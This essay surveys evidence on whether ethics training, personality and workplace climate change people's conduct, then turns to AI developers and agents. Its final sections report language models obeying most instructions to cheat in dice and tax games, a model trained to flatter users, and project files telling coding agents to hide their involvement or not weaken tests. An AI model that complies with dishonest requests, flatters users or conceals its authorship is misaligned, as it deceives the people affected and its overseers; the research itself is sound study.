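One reason is the quality of the tests. A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers can check this, for example, by seeing whether people who do well on a test of citation rules also cite correctly. *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?* (van Loon, Crean and colleagues, 2026) examined 162 articles about evaluating integrity courses and found only 15 tests of research practice with any published evidence of validity or reliability, and only three with strong evidence. Whether or not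 a course improves scores on a poor test, the result shows little about the course.

Some courses may make people worse at handling ethical problems. In 2010, Antes and colleagues gave American research trainees realistic ethical problems before and after integrity courses. The trainees' decisions did not improve overall, and some of their ways of handling problems got worse. The researchers suggested that courses can lead people to overestimate their ability to deal with ethical problems. I would take that possibility seriously, since an overconfident developer would be less likely to ask for help. But this study, too, measured test answers rather than what the trainees did in the laboratory.

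In 2016, Marušić and colleagues reviewed experiments on preventing research misconduct and found the evidence to be of very low quality. In the most promising results, practical exercises, especially those using software that detects copied text, seemed to reduce plagiarism by students. Plagiarism is easier to study than most misconduct because researchers can detect it in the essay itself.

### Teaching students about meat

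Philosophers have run some of the best experiments on observed behaviour by tracking students' food purchases. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to study either the ethics of eating meat or, for comparison, the ethics of giving to charity. Each student read an article, attended a 50-minute discussion and had the option of watching a video. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, from before and after the class.

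Before the class, 52 percent of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, the figure stayed at 52 percent among students who had discussed charity and fell to 45 percent among those who had discussed meat. The groups differed more in their opinions, with 43 percent of the meat group agreeing that eating meat from factory farms was unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. The researchers also gave out food vouchers, but too few students used them to show an effect.

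In a second study, with 730 students, the same researchers found that meat fell from 30 to 23 percent of purchases after the class, while its share stayed constant among students who had not taken it. That makes chance an unlikely explanation. However, the comparison group was not randomised, and the purchase data came from the receipts of only 113 of the students in the class.

These experiments show that ethics teaching sometimes changes what people do, but not why. The argument may have persuaded the students, or they may have copied classmates who stopped ordering burgers. The behaviour was also easy to change, because a student who buys a bean burrito instead of beef loses almost nothing and faces no pressure from a manager.

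More study of ethics doesn't reliably produce better conduct either. Schwitzgebel and Rust compared 198 ethics professors with other professors on eight matters, including eating meat, giving to charity and answering students' emails. The ethicists held stricter views on some of these, but they didn't behave unequivocally better on any of the eight.

### Computing ethics

Computing teachers have taught ethics in many formats. Some add ethical discussions to technical courses, while others set programming exercises with a moral element, such as finding the safest path through a map instead of the shortest. *Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reviews complaints that much of this teaching treats ethical problems as if they had one correct answer. Another complaint is that it relies on rare disasters, which may lead students to think that ethics seldom comes up in ordinary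 work. Stories like the Volkswagen scandal may therefore not make the best lessons.

Seo and colleagues instead adapted Judgment Call, a role-playing game for product teams in industry. Forty-five undergraduates in science and engineering discussed a technology in groups that included several AI agents, each with a different ethical outlook, while another agent moderated. They first identified the people the technology might affect. Then each student wrote reviews from the point of view of one of those people, with an assigned value and attitude. Finally, the groups chose the most serious problems and proposed solutions. The activity took about 75 minutes, so it would fit into an ordinary class.

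The effect size for ethical awareness was 1.43. Taken at face value, this means the average student was more aware afterwards than about 92 percent of students had been beforehand. The effect is nearly twice the average effect of science ethics courses on knowledge, and nine times the effect of the advisers' exam on misconduct.

The researchers measured awareness before and after a single activity in which students practised looking for people whom a product might hurt. Most students would naturally look for such people when a questionnaire came next. The result shows that they had learned to do what the game asked, not that the game works nine times better. It is weak evidence of how they would act at work two years later.

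The effect size also depends on how researchers calculate it. Some divide the average gain by the standard deviation of people's scores, and others by the standard deviation of the gains. An average gain of 5 points is an effect of 0.5 by the first method if the scores have a standard deviation of 10, and 1.0 by the second if the gains have a standard deviation of 5. Effects from before-and-after studies are therefore hard to compare with those from studies of separate groups.

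Noticing a problem also isn't enough to prevent harm, as the GPT-4o testers found. To find out whether the game affects conduct, researchers could randomly assign some classes to play it. They could then count how many of the programs that students in both groups build a year later collect personal data they don't need. Studies that examine the finished product seem to be rare, except for work on giving engineers technical guidance about bias.

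### Randomised trials at work

Some of the best workplace experiments come from the police, whose conduct is easier to observe than most. Weisburd and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned officers in three American cities either to 40 hours of training in procedural justice or to a comparison group without it. Procedural justice means listening to people, treating them respectfully and making decisions neutrally. Both groups patrolled small, high-crime areas. Observers found that the trained officers treated people more fairly. The trained officers also made over 60 percent fewer arrests, and recorded crime in their areas was 14 percent lower. But residents did not rate them as significantly fairer. The trial involved only 28 officers, so a few unusual officers could have influenced the results.

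Harris, Borcan and colleagues tested a course for traffic police in Ghana, where drivers often have to pay bribes. The course encouraged officers to see themselves as agents of change who served the public. Twenty months later, a much longer gap than in most studies, the trained officers had stricter views about misconduct and cheated less in a game played for money. However, the game did not test how they treated drivers on the road. The researchers had official records of officers' work on the job for only some districts, though these were consistent with better conduct soon after the training.

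Health workers are also easy to observe, but observation without a comparison group proves little. *Effects of counseling professional ethics principles on midwifery professional codes of ethics* (2020) describes a study in which students took a 12-hour workshop and then attended three months of morning meetings with ethics professors. When they later presented patients to colleagues, they protected privacy and met several other standards in more than 75 percent of cases. Without knowing how often untrained students did the same, we can't tell whether the training made a difference.

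### What effective training had in common

The training that changed conduct dealt with specific decisions that people would face soon and often. Advisers studied what they owed their clients, students discussed food they bought every week, and police officers practised the conversations that fill their working day. They could all also act on what they had learned without first persuading anyone else.

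They also had to do something with the material. The advisers had to pass an exam to qualify, and the students had to discuss an argument with their classmates. Strong emotion may be useful in the classroom, but it doesn't seem essential, since a securities exam rarely provokes it. Length doesn't seem essential either, because the students' class lasted 50 minutes and the American officers' course lasted 40 hours.

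At least among the advisers, training helped most when they were new to the industry and least when the people around them were cheating. A company that trains new developers but rewards managers for ignoring them should expect the training to help less.

These are guesses from a handful of successes, and some failures had the same features. For instance, the integrity courses that Antes and colleagues studied also dealt with the trainees' own profession, but they didn't improve decisions. The evidence of an effect on professional misconduct is strongest for the advisers' exam, but AI developers don't need a licence, so they have no existing exam to which questions could be added. A company could still require its staff to pass an exam before they can approve a release.

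## Do conscientious people behave more safely at work?

A company could hire people who are already careful and honest instead of training developers to behave better. Psychologists use questionnaires to measure conscientiousness, the personality trait of being careful, dutiful and reliable. Conscientious people break fewer rules at work, and they seem to have somewhat fewer accidents. But most of the evidence comes from employees' reports about themselves, and it concerns misconduct and injuries that people can easily recognise.

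### Character and misconduct

*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work. It sorted the causes into the person (the apple), the issue (the case) and the workplace (the barrel), and found that all three mattered. People who were more willing to manipulate others made more unethical choices. People made fewer when the possible harm was severe, and more in workplaces where everyone looked out for themselves.

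The researchers were surprised to find that several of these causes were better predictors of what people did than of what they intended to do. They suggested that people sometimes act unethically on impulse. If so, vignette studies may understate the effect of character, because they give people time to think.

Psychologists who study personality at work usually look at workplace deviance, meaning voluntary acts that break an organisation's norms and harm it or its members, such as stealing, falsifying records or insulting colleagues. *Interpersonal deviance, organizational deviance, and their common correlates* (Berry, Ones and Sackett, 2007) found that conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable people did less of it. *A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance* (Pletzer, Bentvelzen and colleagues, 2019) estimated that deviance correlates at −.37 with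 conscientiousness and −.36 with agreeableness. Agreeableness better predicts how people treat their colleagues, while conscientiousness better predicts offences against the organisation, such as theft and sabotage.

Honesty-humility, the tendency to be genuine and fair with others, predicts deviance even better. The six-trait HEXACO model of personality adds it to the standard five traits. Pletzer and colleagues found that the six HEXACO traits together explained 32 percent of the variation in deviance, compared with 19 percent for the standard five.

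Part of that advantage may come from asking similar questions twice. *Comparing domain- and facet-level relations of the HEXACO personality model* (2020), by some of the same researchers, combined 29 studies and found that fairness, one component of honesty-humility, explained almost as much deviance as all six traits. But the fairness scale measures whether people avoid fraud, so someone who says he would never cheat and then says he hasn't cheated has given much the same answer twice.

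*Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?* describes six studies, with different tasks and incentives, in which people had a chance to cheat. In each, people with more of the personality trait honesty-humility cheated less. A large reanalysis of such experiments found a medium-to-large relationship between the trait and less cheating. So the trait predicts how people behave, at least in short games.

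Self-reports are more useful than they may seem, because employees know about misconduct that nobody else saw. In 2012 Berry, Carpenter and Barratt found that employees admitted to more deviance than their colleagues and supervisors reported, and that both kinds of report correlated similarly with personality. Still, people who like to look good may exaggerate their carefulness and hide their offences, which would strengthen the correlation between the two.

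Newer findings on conscientiousness are mostly similar. Mackey and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of Interpersonal and Organizational Workplace Deviance Research* (2021) combined 235 samples totalling 66,990 people. According to ScienceForWork's *Decoding Workplace Deviance*, it found that low conscientiousness and a feeling that the employer had broken its promises both predicted offences against the organisation. Ellen and colleagues' *Portrait of a workplace deviant* (2021) also found conscientiousness among the most important predictors of such offences, along with psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people).

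In *Normal and Derailing Personality Predictors of Counterproductive Work Behaviors*, Boudreaux, Muller and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 700 American workers how often they committed 11 kinds of misconduct, including ignoring safety procedures. Traits such as impulsive risk-taking generally explained more of the misconduct than normal personality traits did. Three of the four researchers work for the company that publishes both personality questionnaires used in the study, so an independent replication would be useful.

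### Accidents and injuries

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies of safety at work, excluding driving accidents. It compared personal traits with features of the workplace, including safety climate, which is how employees perceive safety policies and practices. The table shows its results beside the estimates for misconduct from Pletzer and colleagues (2019). All the correlations are corrected for imprecise questionnaires, which makes them somewhat larger than the raw figures.

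| Predictor | Outcome | Correlation | Main source of outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Workplace deviance | −.37 | Self-reports |
| Agreeableness | Workplace deviance | −.36 | Self-reports |
| Conscientiousness | Safe behaviour | .18 | Self-reports |
| Conscientiousness | Accidents and injuries | −.26 | Self-reports |
| One employee's view of the safety climate | Safe behaviour | .49 | Self-reports |
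| One employee's view of the safety climate | Accidents and injuries | −.14 | Self-reports |
| A group's shared view of the safety climate | Safe behaviour | .51 | Mixed |
| A group's shared view of the safety climate | Accidents and injuries | −.39 | Injury records |

The correlation of −.26 between conscientiousness and accidents comes from only four studies with 852 people, and its confidence interval runs from −.40 to −.11. It is also suspiciously large. Christian and colleagues assumed that personality affects accidents through safe behaviour, which correlated with conscientiousness at .18 and with accidents at −.31. If that were the only route, conscientiousness should correlate with accidents at about −.06 (.18 × −.31).

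The way the researchers grouped their measures may explain the gap. Their conscientiousness category included questionnaires about cognitive failures, such as lapses of attention and memory. A worker who often loses concentration may have more accidents even if he follows every safety rule. At least three of the four studies also relied on workers' own reports of accidents, and someone who has just been hurt may be more likely to call himself absent-minded. An earlier study, quoted in *Counterproductive Work Behavior in Russian Nanotechnology Organizations*, found that conscientiousness did not predict accident rates. Its explanation was that people control how hard they try but not whether accidents happen.

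Safety climate seems to matter less than conscientiousness when we compare their correlations among individuals, which are −.14 and −.26. The correlation of −.39 for climate describes groups, so comparing it with −.26 is unfair. Whether a particular worker gets hurt this year is mostly luck, but luck partly averages out over a crew. If everyone in a crew experiences the same climate and accidents otherwise strike independently, a correlation of −.14 among individuals becomes −.39 among crews of nine, even though the climate's effect on each worker is the same. The correlation for conscientiousness might also be stronger if researchers compared crews' average conscientiousness with their injury rates.

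Both kinds of figure link safe behaviour more strongly to the safety climate than to personality. *A Meta-Analysis Of Personality And Workplace Safety* (Beus et al., 2015) likewise found that perceptions of the climate accounted for most of the explained variation in safe behaviour, although personality explained some of it separately. But employees usually rated both the climate and their own behaviour, which may exaggerate the link, since someone who thinks well of their workplace may rate both highly.

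### What a small correlation can do

A trait that correlates at −.2 with misconduct explains only 4 percent of the variation in it, but could still make a worthwhile difference to hiring.

Suppose that 5 percent of a company's staff commit misconduct. Suppose also that conscientiousness and the tendency to offend both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of −.2, and that the 5 percent with the strongest tendency are the ones who offend. About 3.4 percent of the more conscientious half would then offend, compared with 6.6 percent of the other half. A company that hired only from the more conscientious half would have 34 offenders per 1,000 staff instead of 50, a reduction of about a third. That is slightly more than the quarter that researchers found for the advisers' exam.

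The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The company has at least two applicants for every job, and the more conscientious ones are just as skilled. If it has to hire weaker engineers, it may lose some safety that way.
- It has not selected for conscientiousness before. Most employers already prefer reliable people, so the remaining gain is probably smaller.
- The correlation describes a tendency to offend. If −.2 were instead the correlation with a yes-or-no record of offending, the trait would be a stronger predictor than it looks, because such correlations are low when few people offend. The rate would then fall to about 1.7 percent.
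- Applicants answer honestly. People who fill in an anonymous questionnaire for researchers have little to gain by lying, but applicants for a well-paid job do.

The last assumption is the least plausible. *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior* describes a study in which students high in honesty-humility did the least to manage the impression they made in interviews. An employer who only asks applicants about their integrity may therefore favour those who exaggerate it. References and records of past conduct are harder to fake, but they miss undiscovered offences.

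### Hazards that nobody recognises

Even if a company did cut misconduct by a third, its AI systems might not become much safer. A more conscientious developer would be less likely to knowingly break a rule, for example by falsifying a test result. But the developers who trained GPT-4o to please its users were not breaking a rule, and a more conscientious team might have carried out the same plan more thoroughly.

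In the four-component model of moral behaviour, conscientiousness probably contributes most to motivation and character, which come after someone has noticed a problem. Some evidence suggests that it contributes little to knowledge. Christian and colleagues found no studies that measured the correlation between conscientiousness and safety knowledge, so they used a figure from research on learning in general, which was .00 across 1,908 people. Yet safety knowledge correlated with safe behaviour at .61, more strongly than any trait did. A company worried about unfamiliar hazards may gain more by hiring people who understand them than by hiring conscientious people.

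Loyalty can also work against safety. Some employees behave unethically to benefit their employer, for example by hiding a product's defects from customers. *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors' work attitudes, behaviors, and performance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined 55 studies with 18,074 participants and found a correlation of .23 between such behaviour and good citizenship at work, such as helping colleagues and doing more than the job requires. The correlation is small, and good citizenship is not the same as conscientiousness. But the finding suggests that some of the people managers most like to hire would also omit an unfavourable result from a safety report to help the company launch on time.

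In a hypothetical company where 20 of every 100 serious product hazards came from misconduct and 80 from problems that nobody had recognised, cutting misconduct by a third would prevent only about 7 of the 100.

### The conduct of ethics professors

If knowing about hazards helps people avoid them, knowing about ethics might help people behave well, and ethics professors are a convenient group in which to test this. Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed professors and found that ethicists behave no better overall than their colleagues. The gap between belief and conduct was clearest for meat. Sixty percent of the ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of professors in other fields. But 37 percent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of other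 philosophers and 45 percent of professors in other fields.

The researchers did not rely only on what professors said. They checked voting records, for instance, and sent professors emails that appeared to come from students. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel looked for missing books in academic libraries. Obscure modern ethics books, which mainly professors and advanced students borrow, were about 50 percent more likely to be missing than similar books on other areas of philosophy. (I would not conclude much about ethicists from this, since nobody knows who took the books.)

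Schönegger and Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most matters, but this time they reported eating less meat.

These comparisons can't show how studying ethics affects a person, because professors choose their own fields. Perhaps people who struggle to behave well find ethics more interesting, and would behave worse without it. The cause matters less to an employer. An applicant who has studied a lot of moral philosophy may be good at analysing a dilemma, but the employer should not treat those studies as evidence of good character.

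### The same people in different situations

In 1973 Darley and Batson published an experiment with students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk, either about the parable of the Good Samaritan or about jobs for seminary graduates, then walked to another building to give it. The researchers told some students that they were late, some that they were just in time and others that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

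Of the students with time to spare, 63 percent offered to help the groaning man, compared with 45 percent of those who were just in time and 10 percent of those who were late. The researchers decided at random which students would be hurried, so differences in character are unlikely to explain the gap. A developer rushing to meet a launch date is in a similar position, though a safety problem is usually much harder to notice than a person who needs help.

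The study was too small to show that character and moral reminders don't matter, though people often cite it as evidence of that. The students' religious motivations did not predict whether they stopped, but with 40 students, the researchers had an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about .43 or more, larger than any trait correlation in the table. Of the students who were going to talk about the Good Samaritan, 53 percent stopped, compared with 29 percent of the others. This difference was not statistically significant, but it could be real.

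Colleagues are also part of a person's situation. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) used mergers between firms to study whether misconduct spreads between American financial advisers. The mergers gave advisers new colleagues they had not chosen. This mattered because dishonest people may choose to work together, so simply comparing advisers with and without dishonest colleagues would not show whether misconduct spreads.

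The researchers found that advisers were 37 percent more likely to commit misconduct if a merger gave them new colleagues with a history of it. They compared advisers in different branches of the same firm, who had gone through the same merger but gained different colleagues. For example, a firm with branches in Denver and Boston might buy a rival whose Denver staff have records of misconduct and whose Boston staff do not. The researchers estimated that each case of misconduct led to a further 0.59 cases on average through colleagues' influence.

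The effect was stronger between colleagues with similar backgrounds. That fits the idea that advisers learn from one another, since people probably talk more with colleagues who resemble them.

### Do situations matter more than character?

The psychologist Walter Mischel argued in 1968 that personality traits rarely correlate above about .3 with what people do in a particular situation. Many readers concluded that situations must explain most of the rest. But researchers usually report the effects of traits as correlations and those of situations as differences between groups, which look more dramatic. Expressed as a correlation, the effect of hurry on helping in Darley and Batson's experiment is about −.37, the same as Pletzer and colleagues' estimate for conscientiousness and deviance. In 1983 Funder and Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments, including Milgram's on obedience,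 to correlations and got values of around .4.

The experiment also recorded only one act by each student. Traits predict a person's average conduct over many occasions better than they predict any single act, because chance influences partly cancel out. A developer makes hundreds of small decisions about testing and reporting in a year, so a trait that hardly predicts any one of them may predict the developer's overall conduct quite well.

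A study's estimate of the effect of conscientiousness or working conditions depends on how much each varies among the people studied. If a company hires only very conscientious engineers, a study of its staff will find that conscientiousness makes little difference. If everyone there has the same targets and managers, the study can't detect their effect, however large.

Character and situation also change each other's effects. In 2004 Colbert and colleagues found that employees who thought poorly of their work environment were more likely to commit offences against the organisation, but that this relationship was weaker among conscientious employees. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether character or situation matters more. A company that pressures its staff to ignore problems will probably benefit more from conscientious people than one where problems are easy to report, but it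 will also find it harder to keep those people.

The merger study supports both sides of the debate. For any one adviser, a dishonest colleague is part of the situation. But someone hired that colleague, and if his dishonesty spreads, hiring for character does more good than the earlier calculation suggests, because that calculation treated each offender separately.

People also choose where to work, and employers choose whom to hire. Egan, Matvos and Seru found that about half of financial advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of them found new work in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to have more misconduct already. Meanwhile, advisers who had passed the older ethics exam were more likely to leave firms before a scandal. If the same thing happens at AI companies, a company that ignores warnings will gradually lose the people who give them.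 An outsider comparing it with a more careful company could then easily attribute the whole difference to management, although part of it would come from who had stayed.

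## Does a developer's ethics show in the AI system that gets built?

Studies of misconduct and accidents measure what people do at work, but a developer's ethics makes AI safer only if it changes the finished system. One large field experiment that examined finished systems found that most of their bias came from bad training data, and found no sign that the engineers' own biases made a difference.

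### An experiment with 400 engineers

When an AI system makes unfair predictions about women or a minority, people usually blame unrepresentative data or prejudiced programmers. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested both explanations on about 400 machine learning engineers. Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores on a maths test from biographical details in a job application. The engineers trained their programs on one sample of people and used them to make 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 others. The scores came from an international survey of adults' skills, so the researchers could compare every prediction with a real result.

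They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | Biased predictions |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and engineers worked longer |
| Biased | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but not mainly because of less bias |
| Biased | The reminder and technical advice | Less bias among engineers who understood the advice, but worse programs overall than with the reminder alone |

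Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered their design in advance. The biased data covered only people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths, which put women at a disadvantage. This is realistic because companies often train a model on whatever records they have and then use it on everyone.

The researchers also varied the incentives at random within each group. Most participants did the program as graded homework and had to reach a certain accuracy to pass. Some had a higher pass mark than others, and some could earn more extra credit for the same improvement.

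The researchers measured discrimination directly by having the programs predict scores for pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. If a program predicted a score of 270 for the man and 262 for the woman, only gender could explain the 8-point difference.

Biased data caused most of the biased predictions, but the benefit of better data did not come only from the data. About a third came from the engineers' effort. An extra hour of work improved the predictions more when the data were good, so engineers with good data worked longer and responded more strongly to the incentives. A manager who saw only the hours might have thought that these engineers were more conscientious, when in fact they had been lucky in the draw. (Cowgill and colleagues' published summary does not give the size of the total reduction in bias, so it is hard to judge how much a company would gain by copying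 any of these measures.)

### Reminders and technical advice

The reminder improved accuracy mainly by reducing variance (how widely predictions scatter) rather than bias (error in a consistent direction). Suppose engineers' programs underestimate women's scores by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average squared error is 5² + 10², or 125. If a reminder makes engineers check their work more carefully and the standard deviation falls to 8, the average squared error falls to 5² + 8², or 89, which is 29 percent lower. But the programs still underestimate women's scores by 5 points on average. A company that looked only at accuracy could easily conclude that the reminder had made its system fairer.

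The technical advice was a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for unrepresentative data. Engineers can do this by, for example, giving more weight to people the data underrepresent. Engineers who understood the advice reduced bias, but most engineers did not follow it. The researchers did not randomly assign who understood the paper, and those who did were probably better engineers to begin with. Teaching it more thoroughly might therefore help the others less than these results suggest.

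### The engineers' own characteristics

The researchers did not detect less bias in programs written by female and minority engineers, or in programs written by engineers who showed less implicit bias on a psychological test of how strongly people associate gender with careers.

Although the study includes 8.2 million predictions, its precision on this question is limited by its sample of 400 engineers, because gender and attitudes differ only between engineers. About 116 of the engineers were women, so the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between women and men only if the gap was at least 0.3 standard deviations. Only about 20 were Black or Latino, so a gap between them and the other engineers would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations to be detected as reliably.

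The engineers' gender did affect which mistakes they made. Two men's prediction errors were more likely to resemble each other than a man's and a woman's were, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's cancelled out more of the error. For example, if each engineer's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and the two sets correlate at .8, averaging reduces the standard deviation only to 9.5. If they correlate at .4, it falls to 8.4. The result favours mixed-gender teams because their members make different errors, not because they are less prejudiced. VentureBeat initially misinterpreted the paper and had to correct its headline.

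A smaller body of research suggests that programmers' backgrounds can matter in other ways. In *Studying the Transfer of Biases from Programmers to Programs*, Johansen, Pedersen and Johansen (2020) found that cultural metaphors influenced programmers' choices. But a choice in a program is less directly connected to harm than a prediction that researchers can check against someone's real score.

Cowgill and colleagues' experiment has two limitations as a test of developer ethics. About 80 percent of the engineers were university bootcamp students with an average of only 1.2 years' work experience, and the rest were freelancers. More importantly, correcting the bias was in the engineers' own interest. The researchers judged accuracy on a representative sample, so a fairer program generally earned a better mark. The experiment tested whether engineers noticed the problem and could solve it,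 but not whether they would give something up to be fair. A harder test would reward engineers for a program that made more money because it was biased.

Even engineers who care about fairness may check some results less than others. Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave applicants for research jobs a coding task in which a simple mistake led at random to either an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were 20 percent more likely to catch the mistake when the result was unexpected. An engineer who assumes that men are better at maths may therefore have less reason to look for a fault in a program whose results fit that assumption.

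### Programmers who store passwords

Experiments on computer security also examine finished code. A careful programmer stores each user's password as a hash, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse, instead of as readable text. She also adds random data, called a salt, so that two people with the same password have different hashes.

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) studied how 20 computer science students stored passwords. In that study and a 2018 follow-up, no student stored passwords securely without being explicitly told to. Many said they would have stored them securely for a real company.

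For *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues hired 43 freelance programmers who did not know they were in a study. The researchers told about half of them to store passwords securely. Eighteen of the 43 first handed in code that stored passwords as plain text, and 15 of those 18 had not received the instruction.

Many of the others tried to protect the passwords but did it badly. According to Boing Boing's *Front-line programmers default to insecure practices* (2019), only 15 of the 43 used a salt, and 17 copied code from websites. Higher pay did not help much, but with only about 21 people at each rate, the study could reliably detect only effects above 40 percentage points.

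Most of these programmers seem not to have thought about users' safety, or not to have known how to protect it, but they were probably not indifferent to it. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) found that developers who stored passwords insecurely often believed they were following best practice. In that experiment, asking developers to write down how the code should behave before writing it helped only slightly.

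A client's specific instruction made a large difference in the freelancer study, whereas the ACM's general code of ethics had made no detectable difference to answers about dilemmas. Naiakshina concluded in *Developers Not Immune to Sloppy Password Practices* that clients should put security in the task description. This depends on clients knowing what to ask for, and many know less about security than the programmers they hire.

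### Intentions to correct bias

*'It wasn't me'* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024) reports a more optimistic result, though its participants did not write any code. In the study, 263 programmers in the United States each read one of two short texts. One claimed that leading experts hold programmers partly responsible for preventing bias in AI, and the other that experts consider this the job of other people, such as specialised teams and governments. The programmers then rated statements such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups" from 1 to 7.

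Those who had read that they were responsible averaged 5.36, compared with 4.72 for the others (*d* = 0.39). The difference came almost entirely from programmers who were less supportive of equality between social groups. Among them, the text about responsibility raised the average from 3.71 to 5.02. Among the more egalitarian programmers, the averages were 5.61 and 5.70.

Some participants probably gave the answer that seemed expected, since they had just read what experts supposedly thought of them. This makes it less certain that an appeal to responsibility works best on the people least inclined to act, which would be good news. The study also had no group that read a neutral text, so the appeal itself may have had little effect. The difference may instead have arisen because telling programmers that bias was someone else's job lowered their intention to act.

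Cowgill and colleagues' reminder was a similar message, and it did little to reduce bias in the programs. The two studies used different texts and people, so the contrast between their results proves nothing by itself, but we would expect it if engineers' intentions to be fair are easier to change than their ability to write a fair program.

### Written instructions to AI agents

Developers now leave much of their coding to AI agents, which write, test and change code with varying supervision. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that many of an agent's choices look like technical details but are ethical. For example, an agent that adds a feature to an app also decides how long the app keeps personal data and whether blind people can use the new screen. If a developer approves the code without considering these choices, perhaps nobody has made them deliberately.

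A developer can still try to pass on her values by writing them into configuration files, which contain instructions for AI agents working on a project. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public software projects. They used two language models to look for statements that matched any of Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and found at least one such statement in 39.4 percent of the files.

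| Principle | Share of files | A typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before deleting anything |
| Transparency | 16.0% | Explain changes and report failures |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords out of logs |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Do not weaken tests to make them pass |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Make text easy to translate |
| Contestability | 1.2% | Let the user reject or undo changes |
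| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Preserve the user's own style |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Do not overload volunteers with contributions |

The figure of 39.4 percent probably overstates how often developers had ethics in mind. The researchers counted any instruction that matched a principle, so a rule about running tests qualified even if the developer only wanted the software to work. Errors by the language models matter less because they roughly cancel out. About 15 percent of the files the models flagged did not qualify, and the models missed about 11 percent of those that did.

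Most of the instructions protect the people who build the software. In the sample the researchers read closely, 57 percent of the instructions named developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, while only 20 percent named the software's users or society. Even the files that addressed fairness mostly dealt with translation and access for people with disabilities, and none of the 93 in the sample mentioned discrimination.

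Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, found such an instruction in a project file that tells agents to test whether candidates with the same qualifications but different names get different outcomes. Cowgill and colleagues used much the same check for gender. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no such instructions in 93 files is compatible with a true share of up to about 3 percent of files having them.

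However, an instruction doesn't show how the agent or the developer behaves. Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents obeyed, and an agent can lose track of a written rule among everything else it reads. A developer may also have copied the file from another project without much thought. Some instructions work against openness. Of 15 files that dealt with crediting AI for its work, six told agents to leave no trace of their involvement.

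Developers can enforce some rules rather than just state them, such as by using a permission setting to stop an agent from opening the file where a project keeps its passwords. But settings and similar mechanisms made up only 1.4 percent of the files with ethics-related content, although the researchers' method may have missed rules written in code. Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Sixty percent of the accountability files in the sample required a person's approval before the agent acted, while 16 percent called for a person to review the result.

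To test whether written instructions change an agent's behavior, researchers could give the same agent the same tasks with and without the instructions, then count the passwords it leaks and the tests it weakens. They would learn more from this than from counting another 40,000 files.

### Delegating dishonesty

Giving work to a machine may also change how ethically people behave. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a game in which participants saw ten dice rolls and reported the results. They earned 1 cent for reporting a one, 2 cents for a two and so on, so they could earn more by lying.

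When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. Other participants had a simple program report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

- About 75 percent were honest when they had to specify what the program should report for each roll.
- About 50 percent were honest when they trained the program by choosing an honest, a partly dishonest or a completely dishonest set of examples.
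- About 15 percent were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The researchers' explanation, which fits the pattern, is that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the lie. The 15 percent figure is probably misleading, though. The dial had seven settings and only the most accurate one counted as honest, so someone turning it at random would have been "honest" 14 percent of the time. The main results still held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead.

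AI developers often work by choosing examples and setting goals, the methods that produced the most cheating. For instance, a model trained to win users' approval can learn to flatter them without being told to. A developer who would refuse to write "agree with the user even when he is wrong" might readily reward whatever answers users like best.

In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a large language model. In the dice game, they did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked people to. In a second game, about reporting income for tax, they wanted a machine to declare slightly less of their income (82.9 percent on average) than a person (85.0 percent).

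People and language models differed much more in how they responded to instructions than in the instructions they received. People obeyed roughly 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by obeying. The language models obeyed about 60 percent in the tax game and 95 percent in the dice game. If that carries over to software development, an AI agent is less likely than a programmer to refuse when a manager asks for a dishonest program.

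But human refusal may never have been a strong safeguard, because a manager can ask another programmer. Suppose each programmer has a 40 percent chance of agreeing to write the program, and the manager asks three of them in turn. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent.

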